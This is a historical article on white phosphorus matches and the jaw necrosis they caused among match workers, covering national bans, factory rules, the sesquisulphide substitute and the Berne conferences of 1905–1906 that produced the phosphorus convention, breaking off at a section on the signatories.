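# The 1906 Berne Labour Conventions and the Ban on White Phosphorus Matches

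## Phosphorus matches, the disease they caused and the difficulty of acting alone

The Berne conventions are two treaties on working conditions that European governments signed at Berne, Switzerland, on 26 September 1906. The phosphorus convention banned the manufacture, import and sale of matches containing white phosphorus, a poison that destroyed the jawbones of people who worked with it. The night work convention banned women in industry from working at night. These were the first labour treaties among more than two states. A private body, the International Association for Labour Legislation, prepared both.

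Match makers had used white phosphorus since the early 1830s. In 1845 a Viennese surgeon published a description of the disease it caused, and by 1852 an English firm was selling a harmless form of phosphorus at a moderate price. Governments took more than fifty more years to agree on a ban. Part of the reason is that the harmless form did not make the kind of match most people wanted. Competition among the makers explains much of the rest.

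### How a match lights

A friction match needs a substance that catches fire from the slight heat of rubbing and a source of oxygen, usually potassium chlorate, to keep the flame going until the wood burns. Glue holds the mixture on the stick, powdered glass adds friction, and a coat of sulphur or paraffin wax carries the flame from the head to the wood. The main kinds of match differed in the form of phosphorus that started the fire.

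White phosphorus turns yellow in the light, so many writers call it yellow phosphorus. Chemical works extracted it from bone ash and sold it in sticks, which match factories kept under water because it ignites so easily. The British government chemist T. E. Thorpe gave its ignition point as 34°C, below human body temperature, in a passage that the American Bureau of Labor (1910) reprinted in its survey of match factories. White phosphorus also gives off vapour at room temperature, and a very small amount can kill. A paste containing 5 to 7 per cent of it makes a match that lights on any rough surface. The British called this strike-anywhere match a lucifer, and Americans called it a parlor match.

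Red phosphorus is the same element as white phosphorus, with its atoms arranged differently. Anton Schrötter, a chemist in Vienna, established its existence in the 1840s. It forms when white phosphorus is heated to about 230°C in a closed vessel. The powder gives off no vapour and does not dissolve in the digestive juices, and Thorpe wrote that it could reach 350°C without catching fire. It is harmless when pure, but it reacts violently when rubbed against potassium chlorate. The safety match therefore keeps the two apart, with the chlorate in the head and the red phosphorus in a strip on the box. Striking the match brings only a trace of each together.

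Sesquisulphide, a compound of phosphorus and sulphur, made possible a strike-anywhere match that was harmless to its makers. It is a nearly odourless powder and, for practical purposes, not a poison. Two French chemists, Sévène and Cahen, got it to work in matches in the late 1890s. The recipe in the Bureau of Labor survey has 6 parts of sesquisulphide in 100 of paste, about the same share as the white phosphorus it replaced. Factories could change over without much new equipment. The French rules required 3 to 4 per cent of red phosphorus in the sesquisulphide to prevent unstable compounds from forming.

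For roughly forty years before that, buyers had to choose between a poisonous match that struck anywhere and a harmless one that did not. Outside a few countries, most chose the poisonous match. *Modern Sociology* (1901), a column in the British weekly *The Hospital*, attributed this partly to convenience and partly to climate, because the ordinary match kept better and resisted damp better than the safety match in hot and humid places, which mattered to countries that made matches for export. Thomas Oliver, a physician who served with Thorpe on a British government inquiry into the trade, also found that demand for safety matches was growing more slowly than demand for lucifers.

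It is less clear how strong the preference for lucifers was. Danes had no choice after 1875, and by 1910, according to the Bureau of Labor, they hardly knew any match but the safety match and did not want another. So habit probably explains much of the lucifer's popularity, though Denmark's experience does not show how well safety matches would keep in the tropics.

### Where the workers met the fumes

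A visitor to Mr Dixon's factory at Newton Heath, near Manchester, described the work in an 1852 *Pharmaceutical Journal* article, *Lucifer Match Making and Amorphous Phosphorus* ("amorphous" was the usual word for red phosphorus). A steam-driven machine cut blocks of wood into sticks. Before anyone handled phosphorus, workers tied the sticks into bundles and dipped them in melted sulphur.

The danger began when workers stirred the phosphorus into the glue and chlorate, usually with heat, which drove off more vapour. The London surgeon John Simon, in *A Lecture on the Diseases of the Inferior Maxilla* (1851), described a patient, James Brewerton, who had entered the trade when the recipe was still a secret and therefore mixed the paste himself. He did this for half an hour a day, alone in a room that was usually poorly ventilated.

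The next step was dipping. At Newton Heath the paste lay in a thin layer on a stone slab heated from below by steam or hot water. The dipper took a frame about two feet long, which held the sticks apart, and lowered their ends into the paste. The wet matches kept giving off vapour as they dried, in many factories in a heated chamber. Other workers then sorted the dry matches and packed them by hand. Each halfpenny box at Newton Heath passed through the hands of seventeen people, most of them children. The children were between seven and twelve years old on average and worked twelve hours a day, sometimes thirteen.

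Workers took in phosphorus from the air and from their own fingers. Thorpe measured 0.02 milligrams of it in 100 litres of air in a dipping room and 0.12 milligrams in a boxing room. He also found 37.3 milligrams in the water 22 people had used to wash their hands on leaving work. Boxers' hands glowed in the dark. His air samples suggest that boxers were more exposed than dippers, yet the visitor of 1852 found most of the disease in the dipping room, and an earlier *Modern Sociology* column in *The Hospital* (December 1899) also named dippers as the workers most at risk. Both findings could be right if dippers, who bent over the hot paste, breathed in more phosphorus than the general air of the room contained.

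Machines later did much of this work. In a modern American factory of 1909, an endless chain of iron plates carried the splints through paraffin, over a roller wet with paste, around a series of drums for about an hour to dry, and on to the boxes. The Diamond company's works in Liverpool used such a machine, which left only the mixers and a few girls near the phosphorus, and had had no case of the disease by 1901. Few factories did as well, and in the 15 American factories for which the Bureau of Labor had figures, 65 per cent of the 3,383 employees still worked in the fumes. The share was 95 per cent among women and girls, compared with 44 per cent among men and boys, because women and girls did the packing.

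### Phossy jaw

Workers called phosphorus necrosis, the death of the jawbone, "phossy jaw". It usually came on after years in the trade. In Zurich hospital records from 1867 to 1889, summarised by the paediatrician Howard Fischer, the first symptoms appeared about five years after a patient began working with white phosphorus, and the patients' average age was thirty.

The illness began with toothache. The gums swelled, teeth fell out or were pulled, and the empty sockets did not heal. Pus collected and broke through into the mouth or out through the skin of the neck. By Fischer's account, parts of the bone were dead after about three months. A dead piece might work loose by itself over many months, or a surgeon might cut it out, and some patients lost the entire lower jaw. The smell was so bad that relatives could not stay in the room. In 1852 the museum of the Manchester Infirmary displayed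 the lower jaw of a young woman who was by then back at work in the match factory. The disease could also appear after a worker had left the trade. Another Manchester woman had been in a silk mill for about a year and a half before it appeared.

The first cases came from Vienna. Oliver wrote that the surgeon Lorinser diagnosed a match worker, Marie Jankovits, in 1838. Simon, who wrote much closer to the event, dated Lorinser's paper to early 1845 and its earliest cases to 1839. Stockman, in *On the Cause of So-Called Phosphorous Necrosis of the Jaw in Match-Workers* (1899), counted nine Viennese cases between 1839 and 1845. Whichever year is right, the disease appeared within about six years of the phosphorus match, and doctors in Nuremberg, Strasbourg, Berlin, Lyons, Paris, Manchester and London soon reported it too.

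It is hard to establish how common the disease was. The medical note *Phosphor-Necrosis* (1865) records that a health commission at Lyons found twelve cases and concluded that one workman in ten was liable to the disease. Oliver later gave far lower figures of under 1 per cent of match makers in Britain, 1.6 to 3 per cent in Switzerland and 2 to 3 per cent in France. The rate depends a good deal on which workers are counted. The British inquiry had 36 recorded cases from 1894 to 1898 in factories with 3,134 workers, or just over 1 per cent. But *The Hospital*'s writer pointed out that 1,613 of those workers had nothing to do with phosphorus. Among the other 1,521, the rate was 2.4 per cent over the five years.

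Even that figure is probably too low, because employers hid cases. The London firm Bryant and May paid a fine for failing to report 17 of them, according to Devlin's *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (2023). In Germany, inspectors complained that manufacturers, poor-law doctors and patients all concealed the disease.

Estimates of how many patients died vary even more.

| Group of patients | Cases | Known deaths | Share | Source |
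|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorinser's patients, Vienna, to 1845 | 9 | 5 | 56% | *Phosphor-Necrosis* |
| Cases reported in Britain to 1899 | 102 | 19 | 19% | Bureau of Labor |
| Patients of Dr Garman, Bryant and May's medical officer | 51 | 9 | 18% | Bureau of Labor |
| Cases recorded in Britain, 1894 to 1898 | 36 | 3 | 8% | *Modern Sociology* |
| Cases notified in Britain, 1900 to 1907 | 12 | 5 | 42% | Bureau of Labor |

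The British groups overlap, and the first and last are too small to support firm conclusions. Mortality in Fischer's Zurich records was as high as 40 per cent, but hospitals tend to see the worst cases. A fair estimate for Britain is about one death in every five cases. The most dangerous form was disease of the upper jaw, from which infection could spread to the brain.

Doctors argued about the cause from the beginning. Simon taught that the disease attacked only people with decayed teeth, through which the vapour reached the membrane covering the jawbone. He relied on experiments by the Nuremberg chemist von Bibra, who found that rabbits developed the disease in phosphorus fumes only if he had first laid that membrane bare. However, Professor Naumann reported in *The Phosphor Necrosis* (1893) that workers with sound teeth also fell ill, though only a third as often as those with bad teeth.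 Stockman suspected tuberculosis of the jaw, and Oliver thought that phosphorus caused the first damage and bacteria from the mouth caused the rest. The dispute mattered in practice because, if the poison entered through bad teeth, an employer could keep using white phosphorus and send the workers to a dentist.

A new explanation for phossy jaw came from bisphosphonates, drugs that slow bone loss in osteoporosis and cancer. Some patients who took them developed exposed, dying jawbone, and *The phosphorous necrosis of the jaws and what can we learn* (Jacobsen, Zemann and colleagues, 2012) notes that doctors raised a possible connection with phossy jaw soon after the first reports. The surgeon Robert Marx declared the question settled in a 2008 paper, which the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology quotes on the similarity between the two diseases in *What characterized the so-called “phossy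 jaw” epidemic of the late 1800’s/early 1900’s*.

DentistryIQ's *The return of the dreaded 'Phossy Jaw'* (2009) describes a proposed mechanism in which phosphorus vapour combines with other chemicals in the body to form a bisphosphonate. This settles in bone and poisons the osteoclasts, the cells that break down old bone so that new bone can replace it. The jaw is affected first because it renews itself faster than the long bones do.

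Devlin does not accept this and regards the cause as still unknown. If the breakdown of bone had stopped, the dead pieces should be dense, but surviving descriptions say they were porous and eaten away. X-rays from the 1940s also lack the widespread hardening of bone that is typical of the drug disease. He suspects that paste on the fingers acted locally on the gums, and points out that doctors rarely reported effects elsewhere in the body. However, over thirty years a doctor at Grammont, a Belgian match town, treated more than 30 people whose bones, especially the thigh bone, had snapped under an effort as small as stepping onto a pavement. Paste acting on the gums does not readily explain these fractures. The mechanism remains unknown, but by 1900 nobody seriously doubted that white phosphorus caused the disease.

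### Why a maker or a country hesitated to switch alone

In 1852 the visitor found a large box of red phosphorus, not yet unpacked, in the owner's office at Newton Heath. A small trial had shown the owner that red phosphorus was more expensive to use because the paste needed more of it. The visitor thought the main objection was that a bad batch made with the new material would damage the trade, while the existing paste never failed and demand for matches was unceasing. If the owner had switched, he would have borne both the expense and the risk alone.

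A maker who gave up white phosphorus while his rivals kept it bore the extra cost of the safe method on every box. The harm from white phosphorus fell on the workers and hardly ever on customers, who had little reason to pay more for a match that lit no better. The maker therefore had to accept a smaller profit or raise his price and lose sales to factories that still used white phosphorus. This competition gave each maker a reason not to go first, even though all of them might have been content to see white phosphorus disappear from the whole trade at once. The problem was worse before sesquisulphide became available, because a maker who switched to safety matches was also selling a less popular product.

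Under a national law, all domestic makers bear the same extra cost, and a ban on imports keeps foreign white phosphorus matches out of the shops. But the law cannot protect those makers abroad, where they still compete with rivals who use the cheaper paste. In Britain in 1899, people feared that exports would be "driven into the hands of competitors working under no restriction", as Devlin found in a newspaper of the time. Belgian manufacturers told their government as early as 1895 that they wanted a ban as soon as other countries would take the same step. Sweden forbade the use of poisonous matches at home but let its factories keep making them for export. A ban cost Luxembourg almost nothing because it had no match industry.

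A treaty offered the exporting countries a way to act together, provided that enough of them joined. After a government signs a treaty, the country is usually bound only once the government ratifies it, or formally confirms its consent, often after a vote in parliament. A state that did not sign at the start can accede later, which binds it in a single step.

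## National bans, factory rules and the search for a substitute, 1872 to 1903

Finland banned white phosphorus in its match factories in 1872 and Denmark did the same in 1874, more than twenty years before anyone could make a harmless strike-anywhere match. People in both countries switched to the safety match. According to the University of Bristol's *Safety Matches*, safety matches became widely used only where governments banned white phosphorus matches.

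Before turning to a ban, Denmark tried strict factory rules, which its health commission drew up in 1866. The ministry of justice later found a disproportionate number of cases in a factory that obeyed all of them, and the Royal College of Health concluded that rules had never removed the danger anywhere. The government also expected employers to find a ban less burdensome than more rules, because they could make harmless matches in the same buildings. Its other reasons were fires and poisonings outside the match factories. The Bureau of Labor reports that strike-anywhere matches had caused 291 of 5,041 fires in the ten years to 1872, and that phosphorus matches accounted for 18 of 32 poisonings between 1857 and 1872.

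The Danish law prohibited every match, with or without white phosphorus, except those made to strike on a specially prepared surface. Makers therefore had no reason to experiment with new strike-anywhere recipes. Offenders paid a fine of 20 to 200 kroner and forfeited the matches. Over the next thirty-five years Denmark had no known case of phosphorus necrosis.

### Why the first Swiss ban failed

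The Swiss trade centred on Frutigen, a poor district in the canton of Bern. According to Egli (2025), in *The dark history of Frutigen's match factories*, by 1881 the district had 22 new factories besides the original one of 1850, and they met about half of Swiss demand. Most had between five and twenty workers and very little capital, and they fought a ruinous price war. Doctors documented more than 100 cases of necrosis in the area between 1850 and 1900. About 200 people worked in the trade at a time, so Egli puts the risk to each worker at over 1 per cent a year, or more than one in ten over ten years.

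The canton of Bern had required ventilation, washing facilities and monthly medical visits since 1865, but many match firms could not afford to comply and the authorities often failed to check. In 1879 the new federal factory inspectors counted 617 workers in 26 factories, besides an unknown number who worked at home. Only one small firm made safety matches. *Der Kampf gegen die Phosphornekrose in den Zündholzfabriken der Schweiz* (1938), by the former federal factory inspector Wegmann, gives these figures. The 1879 inspectors recommended banning white phosphorus matches, though they worried about what would replace them. None of the substitutes that makers had tried over the previous twenty years had been satisfactory, and the inspectors could recommend only the safety match.

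The Swiss parliament passed the ban in December 1879. Manufacture and imports had to stop on 1 January 1881, and sales six months later. Unlike the Danish law, the Swiss law let makers produce strike-anywhere matches from other materials, under conditions the government would set.

The public disliked safety matches, which also cost more, and demanded a match that would strike anywhere. Few makers knew how to produce one without white phosphorus. Men who called themselves chemists travelled the country selling recipes. One recipe combined red phosphorus and potassium chlorate in the head, a mixture that the safety match was designed to avoid. Some of the new matches caught fire on the railways, and in September 1881 the Swiss Central Railway complained to the government and demanded better packaging. People called the new matches *allumettes fédérales*, "federal matches", and considered them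 worse and more dangerous than the old ones.

Meanwhile makers went on producing the old match in secret, increasingly in people's homes, and smugglers brought in more. Workers who fell ill now had to hide it. In March 1882 an expert commission found that secret production had increased the number of necrosis cases. It advised the government to keep the ban and also to forbid all the new Swiss strike-anywhere matches, so that only safety matches would remain legal, as in Denmark. The government agreed, but parliament repealed the ban in June 1882. Makers could use white phosphorus again from October, after a ban of 21 months.

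Egli attributes the repeal mainly to pressure from Frutigen, where match makers had met in October 1881 to demand their old trade back and a higher import duty. Bolliger (2010), in *Kein Staatsmonopol gegen die Gefahren des gelben Phosphors*, stresses the smuggling and secret production that followed when the new matches proved to be a fire hazard. Wegmann argues that the ban failed because the government could not offer people a cheap match that struck anywhere and neither poisoned nor exploded, which accounts for both the pressure from Frutigen and the illegal trade.

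The lack of a good substitute made a ban unpopular and hard to enforce, but not impossible. Denmark had no good substitute either, and its ban held. This was probably partly because the Danish law's wording ruled out the dangerous experiments that discredited the Swiss ban. Switzerland also had many tiny workshops and home workers, whom inspectors could hardly watch.

The Swiss inspectors asked again for a ban in 1886, or failing that, a state monopoly on match production. The government chose the monopoly, which required a change to the constitution. In September 1895 only 43.2 per cent of voters supported it, and Frutigen itself voted against it.

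### What factory rules could do

Most governments tried to make work with white phosphorus safer before they considered banning it. Their rules required employers to keep the dangerous processes in separate rooms, draw off the fumes with fans or chimneys, and provide overalls and washing facilities. Some rules also limited the share of phosphorus in the paste. The Bureau of Labor collected many of these rules, and the table gives a selection.

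| Country | Medical checks | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, from 1870 | Every three months | No more than six months at a time mixing or dipping, then at least two months away |
| Germany, under an act of 1884 | Every three months, with a certificate of health before starting | Airtight mixing vessels; 10 cubic metres of air per worker in packing rooms |
| Belgium, from 1890 | Every month, at the employer's expense | No more than 8 per cent white phosphorus in the paste |
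| Hungary, rules in force in 1899 | Every three months | Cloths soaked in turpentine in the workrooms; washing places for a fifth of the workers at once |
| Netherlands, from 1898 | A certificate every two months for women and under-16s | No women or under-16s in rooms with paste of more than 5 per cent white phosphorus |
| Japan, rules in force by 1910 | No one with decayed teeth | No more than 10 per cent white phosphorus in the paste |

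Small makers could least afford these precautions. The Bureau of Labor found that strict rules helped drive small firms out of business and concentrate the trade among a few firms. Some makers defied the limits on phosphorus and made illegal matches.

Medical checks gave workers who needed the wage good reason to hide their symptoms. Hungarian factories had to display a notice asking workers to report swollen gums or loose teeth, but it also warned that anyone with such symptoms was sure to lose his place in the dangerous rooms at the next examination. Norwegian firms reduced this incentive by paying the dentist and making up lost wages, yet Norway still recorded 28 cases between 1880 and 1893.

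Some of the remedies were of little use. Swiss factories hung up bowls of turpentine because its vapour was supposed to improve the air. Wegmann once watched a worker cut up a loaf-sized lump of hardened paste by hand while phosphorus vapour filled the room with a dense fog, and he doubted that a bowl of turpentine would help much.

Norway's later figures suggest that the number of people exposed mattered more than the precautions. Norwegian factories were making fewer of the poisonous matches, and the number of people working directly with white phosphorus fell from 306 in 1896 to 123 in 1900 and 88 in 1904. Three of these workers developed necrosis in 1896, two in 1900 and none in 1904. The numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but they do not show the work becoming safer between 1896 and 1900.

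### Britain's hidden cases and the report of 1899

In July 1888 about 1,400 women and girls walked out of Bryant and May's factory in the East End of London after the firm dismissed one of them. The University of Kent's *Women, Work and Health* (2018) puts the stoppage at 16 days. The company ended its fines for lateness and its deductions for paste and brushes, and it recognised the workers' new union. The only concession that bore directly on the disease was a separate room for meals, where phosphorus would not get into the food. The strikers had asked mainly for better treatment over pay, and the firm kept using white phosphorus for about twelve more years.

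In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a competing factory near Bow. It used red phosphorus, paid about twice the usual wage and sold its matches as "Lights in Darkest England", according to *Phossy Jaw*, a timeline on a website about the match girls. At first these matches cost about three times as much as ordinary ones. Many of the Army's supporters bought them anyway, but too few other customers did, and in 1901 Bryant and May took over the factory. The venture suggests that goodwill could cover the extra cost of red phosphorus only on a small scale, although the price also had to cover the higher wages.

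The law by then required employers to report cases of phosphorus poisoning. In 1898 a Bryant and May worker named Cornelius Lean died of it, and the inquiries that followed his inquest uncovered 17 cases that the firm had not reported. The Home Office prosecuted the firm over one of them, a woman named Caroline Hawkins, the *Daily Chronicle* reported (National Archives, *The Match Girls’ Strike source 3b*). The factory inspector, Vaughan, told the court that the firm had assured inspectors it had no cases, and that after a death that May it had denied knowing of any earlier one (National Archives, *The Match Girls’ Strike source 3c*). In fact six of its workers had died since 1893. The fines and costs came to £25 9s, which the firm could easily afford (University of Manchester, *Match girls were trailblazers for workers’ rights, argues researcher*).

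That July the Home Secretary told the House of Commons that inspectors had visited every match factory in the country. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that he also described the work of three experts: Thorpe, Oliver and the dental surgeon George Cunningham. Oliver had already been to the main French factories. The three men's reports reached the Commons in February 1899.

Wood (1902) drew on their work in *Report on the Manufacture of Matches* to survey the British trade. In 1897 the trade employed 4,152 people, about three-quarters of them women and girls, and more than a third of the workforce was under 18. Three firms employed about 2,900 of the workers. The factories used 60 tons of white phosphorus a year and less than 4 tons of red.

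Oliver and Cunningham disagreed about the remedy. Oliver believed that only a complete ban on white phosphorus would make the trade safe, but he did not think the government could ignore the commercial consequences. If factories kept using it, he wanted them to use closed mixing vessels, fit a ventilating hood over every packing bench and move each worker to a different department every few weeks. Cunningham thought proper precautions and stronger rules would be enough. The Home Office and Parliament accepted Cunningham's view, and Britain continued to allow white phosphorus under tighter regulation.

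Reported cases fell from 21 in 1898 to 8 in 1899, 3 in 1900 and 4 in 1901. The new rules probably helped, but they do not account for the whole fall. The 1898 figure may include some of the cases that Bryant and May had hidden. The firm, one of the largest employers in the trade, also abandoned the dangerous process. Its managing director wrote to Oliver in 1901 that it had not used "an ounce of yellow phosphorus" for nearly ten months.

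### The French monopoly and the sesquisulphide match

France made match making a state monopoly in 1872, so the state employed every match worker who fell ill and had to pay the resulting costs. A private maker might dismiss a sick worker and leave her family or a charity to pay, but the French treasury could save money by preventing the disease. The Bureau of Labor attributes France's decision to give up white phosphorus to this calculation and describes the decision as a quick matter of business policy.

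Gordon, in *Union Struggle, 1896–1898*, describes a slower process, in which the Ministry of Finances resisted the match workers' demands. The ministry rejected one harmless recipe, saying the factories lacked suitable equipment, and another because the matches were difficult to light. The editor of the newspaper *l'Intransigeant* replied that the state's ordinary matches already failed to light six times out of eight.

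The state monopoly had no legal competitors, but its matches were so poor that smuggled ones sold well. If a ban had made its matches more expensive or less convenient, it would have lost still more customers to smugglers, who would have kept using white phosphorus. Parliament and the ministry therefore considered action against smuggling as a way to make a ban affordable.

The sesquisulphide match of Sévène and Cahen removed most of these objections. The Bureau of Labor dates the French prohibition to 1897, while other accounts give 1898. The union and the cost of sickness both seem to have influenced the decision. The union's campaign kept the question before parliament, and the cost gave the state a financial reason to act, but the ministry resisted a ban until it had a match that people would buy.

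At the state works at Pantin-Aubervilliers, outside Paris, the workers' health improved at once and claims for compensation stopped. Oliver wrote in 1908 that the French factories had had no cases of poisoning, fires or explosions since the change. In practice, the new matches did not spoil at sea or in hot climates, though people had at first expected them to. This was important for the exporting countries, which had complained that safety matches spoiled in those conditions. The Belgian government had offered a prize of 50,000 francs for an invention like the new match.

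The two chemists' process was patented, so makers abroad needed a licence. Accounts differ on who obtained the British rights. According to the *Chronology of the global match industry*, Bryant and May acquired them in 1900. The Bureau of Labor instead names the Diamond Match Company as the original licensee for both Britain and the United States, and adds that Diamond let other British makers use the process at the same royalty it paid. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same arrangement. By 1910, British makers could use sesquisulphide on equal terms, though they still had to pay for it.

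Nobody could count on this in 1902. Wood found that three British firms had abandoned white phosphorus but kept the composition of their new paste a trade secret. He also wrote that nobody in Britain was making sesquisulphide matches. He was probably wrong, because Oliver, who was in touch with Bryant and May, presented the firm's new paste as an example of sesquisulphide.

Wood was writing at the request of the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, to answer questions from the International Association's office. He opposed a British ban for the time being, unless it came by international arrangement, because of the large export trade to the tropics. He would support a ban if Bryant and May's new match could stand the heat, provided the firm disclosed the recipe and other makers could use it without infringing a patent. He evidently saw that a ban would otherwise give the market to whoever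 controlled the substitute.

### New bans and the problem of exports

Switzerland adopted its second ban in 1898, and it took effect on 1 July 1900. Egli reports that no new cases of necrosis occurred after that date. Some factory owners in Frutigen closed down, complaining that the new matches were more complicated and more expensive to make. The new process therefore still cost more, at least for small firms. But the public could now have a strike-anywhere match without white phosphorus, and parliament did not have to withdraw this ban as it had the first.

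The Netherlands restricted the employment of women and children in June 1898 and introduced a complete ban in 1901. In June 1879 the German parliament had asked the chancellor to take the first steps towards a ban and to consider raising the import duty as well, according to an index entry in the Reichstag's *Zündhölzer*. The higher duty would have protected German makers in their home market if they had to give up the cheaper paste. The government instead relied on factory rules, which failed to end the disease, and Germany did not pass a law against white phosphorus matches until 1903.

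France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Germany all decided on bans within about six years of the sesquisulphide match. In the previous twenty-five years, only Finland, Denmark and Switzerland had done so, and Switzerland later abandoned its ban. This timing is good evidence that a better substitute made bans easier, but it may not have been the only cause, because inspectors in several countries also reported during those years that factory rules did not work.

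Russia reduced the use of white phosphorus by taxing matches made with it. A law of 1892 doubled the excise duty on these matches, and factories gradually switched to safety matches. In April 1905 another law doubled the duty on all matches. If white phosphorus matches were still taxed at twice the ordinary rate, this doubled the difference in money between the two duties but left their ratio unchanged. By 1906 only one Russian factory used white phosphorus exclusively. Eight others used it alongside harmless materials, and 93 did not use it at all.

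According to the Bureau of Labor's summary, one Russian match in fifty contained white phosphorus that year. Its detailed figures, 449 million matches with white phosphorus and nearly 245 billion without, put the share at about one in 550. By either figure, the tax nearly eliminated the poisonous match without a formal ban. Russian makers replaced it largely with the safety match, which had been available for decades. The effect on workers' health is harder to determine because Russia did not require employers to report cases.

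Sweden was the leading producer of safety matches, and fewer than one in ten of its match workers made the poisonous phosphorus kind. In 1882 Rääf, a member of the upper chamber of parliament, argued that banning the sale of phosphorus matches would benefit Swedish manufacturers. He expected them to sell more safety matches at home, and also abroad once foreign customers learned that Sweden had banned phosphorus matches as harmful.

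In 1891 a parliamentary commission unanimously recommended a ban on white phosphorus matches, but parliament rejected the advice, arguing that regulation should be enough. In 1897 the lower chamber voted to prohibit their import, export and sale. The majority in the upper chamber objected that nobody had found an effective substitute and that, without an international agreement, a complete ban would badly damage the export trade.

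As a compromise, Sweden banned domestic sales from July 1901 but let factories continue to produce for export. The historical and statistical handbook *Sweden* attributes the ban to the danger of phosphorus to health and the use of matches to induce abortions. The ban protected Swedish buyers but not the workers who still dipped and packed matches for export. Sweden had 17 cases of necrosis between 1902 and 1906, in some of the most technically advanced factories in Europe.

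Leading match makers in Austria-Hungary had long wanted to stop using white phosphorus, but they feared foreign competition, above all from Japan. Japanese factories had already taken much of Norway's trade in phosphorus matches with the East Indies.

In Belgium, the national council for public hygiene proposed a ban in 1880, but commercial interests blocked it. The government introduced factory rules in 1890 instead. Makers found them so irksome that by 1895 they had joined their workers in favouring a ban, provided that other countries did the same. The rules had made white phosphorus more expensive to use, which narrowed its advantage over the harmless methods. The sesquisulphide match was not yet on the market, so the makers were offering to give up white phosphorus before they had another strike-anywhere match to replace it.

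## How the Berne conferences of 1905 and 1906 produced the phosphorus treaty

In 1895 the Belgian match makers who wanted a common ban could ask only their own government for it, because no international body dealt with labour and governments treated factory conditions as a domestic matter. The idea of common rules dated back to the early 1840s, when Daniel Legrand, a manufacturer from Alsace, sent memoranda to European governments urging them to protect workers by international agreement. According to the International Labour Office's *The International Protection of Women Workers* (1921), his proposals dealt almost entirely with children and girls.

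The idea gained force as transport became cheaper and competition grew. According to *The work of the International Labor Organization*, few nations remained economically isolated by the start of the twentieth century, and employers in countries with shorter hours, limits on child labour or rules on dangerous machines were at a disadvantage abroad. Match makers faced a small and unusually clear version of this problem.

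### The Swiss proposals and the Berlin conference of 1890

Switzerland made the first official attempt to negotiate international rules for factory work in 1881, when its government, the Federal Council, asked the main industrial countries whether they would take part. The Belgian government described the replies as far from encouraging in the Kamer der Volksvertegenwoordigers' *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van de internationale Overeenkomst betreffende verboden nachtarbeid* (1907), a bill to approve the night work convention.

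Prospects looked better in 1889, and Switzerland invited the same countries to a conference. Germany decided at almost the same time to hold one on the same subject in Berlin, and the Swiss dropped their plan to give the work a better chance of success. They had some reason to doubt Germany's commitment. Dodis' *Internationale Konferenz für Arbeiterschutz in Berlin 15.-29.03.1890*, a file of Swiss diplomatic papers, lists a telegram of 27 February 1890 reporting that the German chancellor, Bismarck, seemed to take no interest in the preparations and was telling people close to him that he would soon resign. He left office during the conference.

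The Berlin conference met from 15 to 29 March 1890, with delegates from about fifteen European states. They soon found that industrial conditions differed too much between countries for a common law, and they could agree only on recommendations. For women, these included an end to underground work in mines and night work in industry, a limit of 11 hours a day, and four weeks off after childbirth. The delegates also recommended restrictions in especially unhealthy or dangerous occupations, which would have covered match making in general terms.

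The Berlin recommendations did not bind any government, but the International Labour Office credited the ideas discussed there with leading most industrial states of western Europe to pass some of these measures. By 1906, Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Norway had all banned women from underground work. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Berlin, because Britain had banned women from the mines in 1842 and other countries might have followed without a conference. But the recommendations gave reformers in each country a list that their own government had helped to write.

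Switzerland tried again in 1896 and failed. Over fifteen years it had learned that governments would discuss labour law in general terms but would not negotiate a treaty on it, and nobody had yet given them a draft narrow enough to sign.

### The International Association and its first two subjects

Private reformers took up that task. After congresses at Zurich and Brussels in 1897 and at Paris in 1900, they founded the International Association for Labour Legislation, and its central office opened in Basel on 1 May 1901. The office gathered information about labour conditions and laws in different countries. Wood, for instance, wrote his 1902 report on the British match trade in answer to its questions.

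The Association could not make treaties or summon governments to a conference, but it could do the preparatory work and ask a government to send the invitations. *The League and Labour* describes "much negotiation with Foreign Offices" before officials from the different countries met. Switzerland, which had already tried three times, was the natural host.

The Association began with white phosphorus and women's night work. The Belgian government told its Chamber of Representatives that these subjects were well chosen because they seemed likely to meet the fewest obstacles to an international solution. It was a modest choice, since long working hours affected far more people than phossy jaw did, but a treaty on hours would have raised costs in every factory in Europe.

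White phosphorus was one of the smallest subjects in labour law. Even in Britain the match trade employed only a few thousand people, and sesquisulphide was a known substitute. Several countries had already banned white phosphorus matches, so their governments could sign a treaty without changing their policy.

The treaty on women's night work would also require little change from many of its members, since most of the western European countries concerned already had some kind of ban. The International Labour Office thought that probably no more than a few thousand women actually worked at night in those countries. Night work looked like a much larger subject than phosphorus because the Association estimated that a million women were "liable" to it, or 1.35 million if America and Australia were included. That estimate covered women in states where the law allowed night work, whether or not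 they did any.

The ban on night work for women spread its costs thinly over many industries, while the phosphorus ban put its whole cost on the match trade. This difference became important later. In the exporting countries, the trade had a few large firms that knew exactly which foreign rivals would gain if they had to change their own paste.

### The draft of 1905 and its condition

At the Association's request, the Swiss government called a conference at Berne, which met from 8 to 17 May 1905. The conference was consultative and technical, so the delegates could draft a treaty but could not commit their governments to it. After long and difficult discussions, they adopted a final act containing two texts, each titled "Bases of an International Convention". IALS's *Final Act of the Conference on the protection of workmen*, an entry in a London law library's treaty index, dates the act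 to 16 May.

The next day in New Zealand, the Taranaki Daily News' *Protection of Workers* (1905) printed a cable from London reporting that the conference had adopted "the basis" of a convention to prohibit white phosphorus matches. That wording was accurate, because in May 1905 no state had yet promised to ban anything.

By most accounts, the phosphorus draft was to take effect only if every state represented at the conference joined, along with Japan, one of the largest producers, which had not taken part. This closely matches Belgium's later explanation for staying out. Its government told the Chamber of Representatives that it had not felt able to join because Japan and some of the states represented in 1905 had not accepted.

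A condition like this addresses the fear of going first. Belgium, for example, could promise to ban white phosphorus if, and only if, Sweden, Britain, Austria-Hungary, Japan and the rest did the same. If they all agreed, Belgian makers would pay more for their paste, but so would their competitors. If one refused, the promise would lapse and Belgian makers would carry on as before. Neither Belgium nor any other country in the same position would therefore risk anything by agreeing.

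The drawback was that any one state could then stop the ban everywhere. The 1905 terms gave this power to Japan, whose manufacturers were winning export markets with cheap phosphorus matches and had the most to lose from a ban. They also gave it to countries with hardly any match trade, which might fail to join through delay or lack of interest. A state willing to ban white phosphorus also had no reason to pass its own law while it waited for the others.

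### Who signed in 1906

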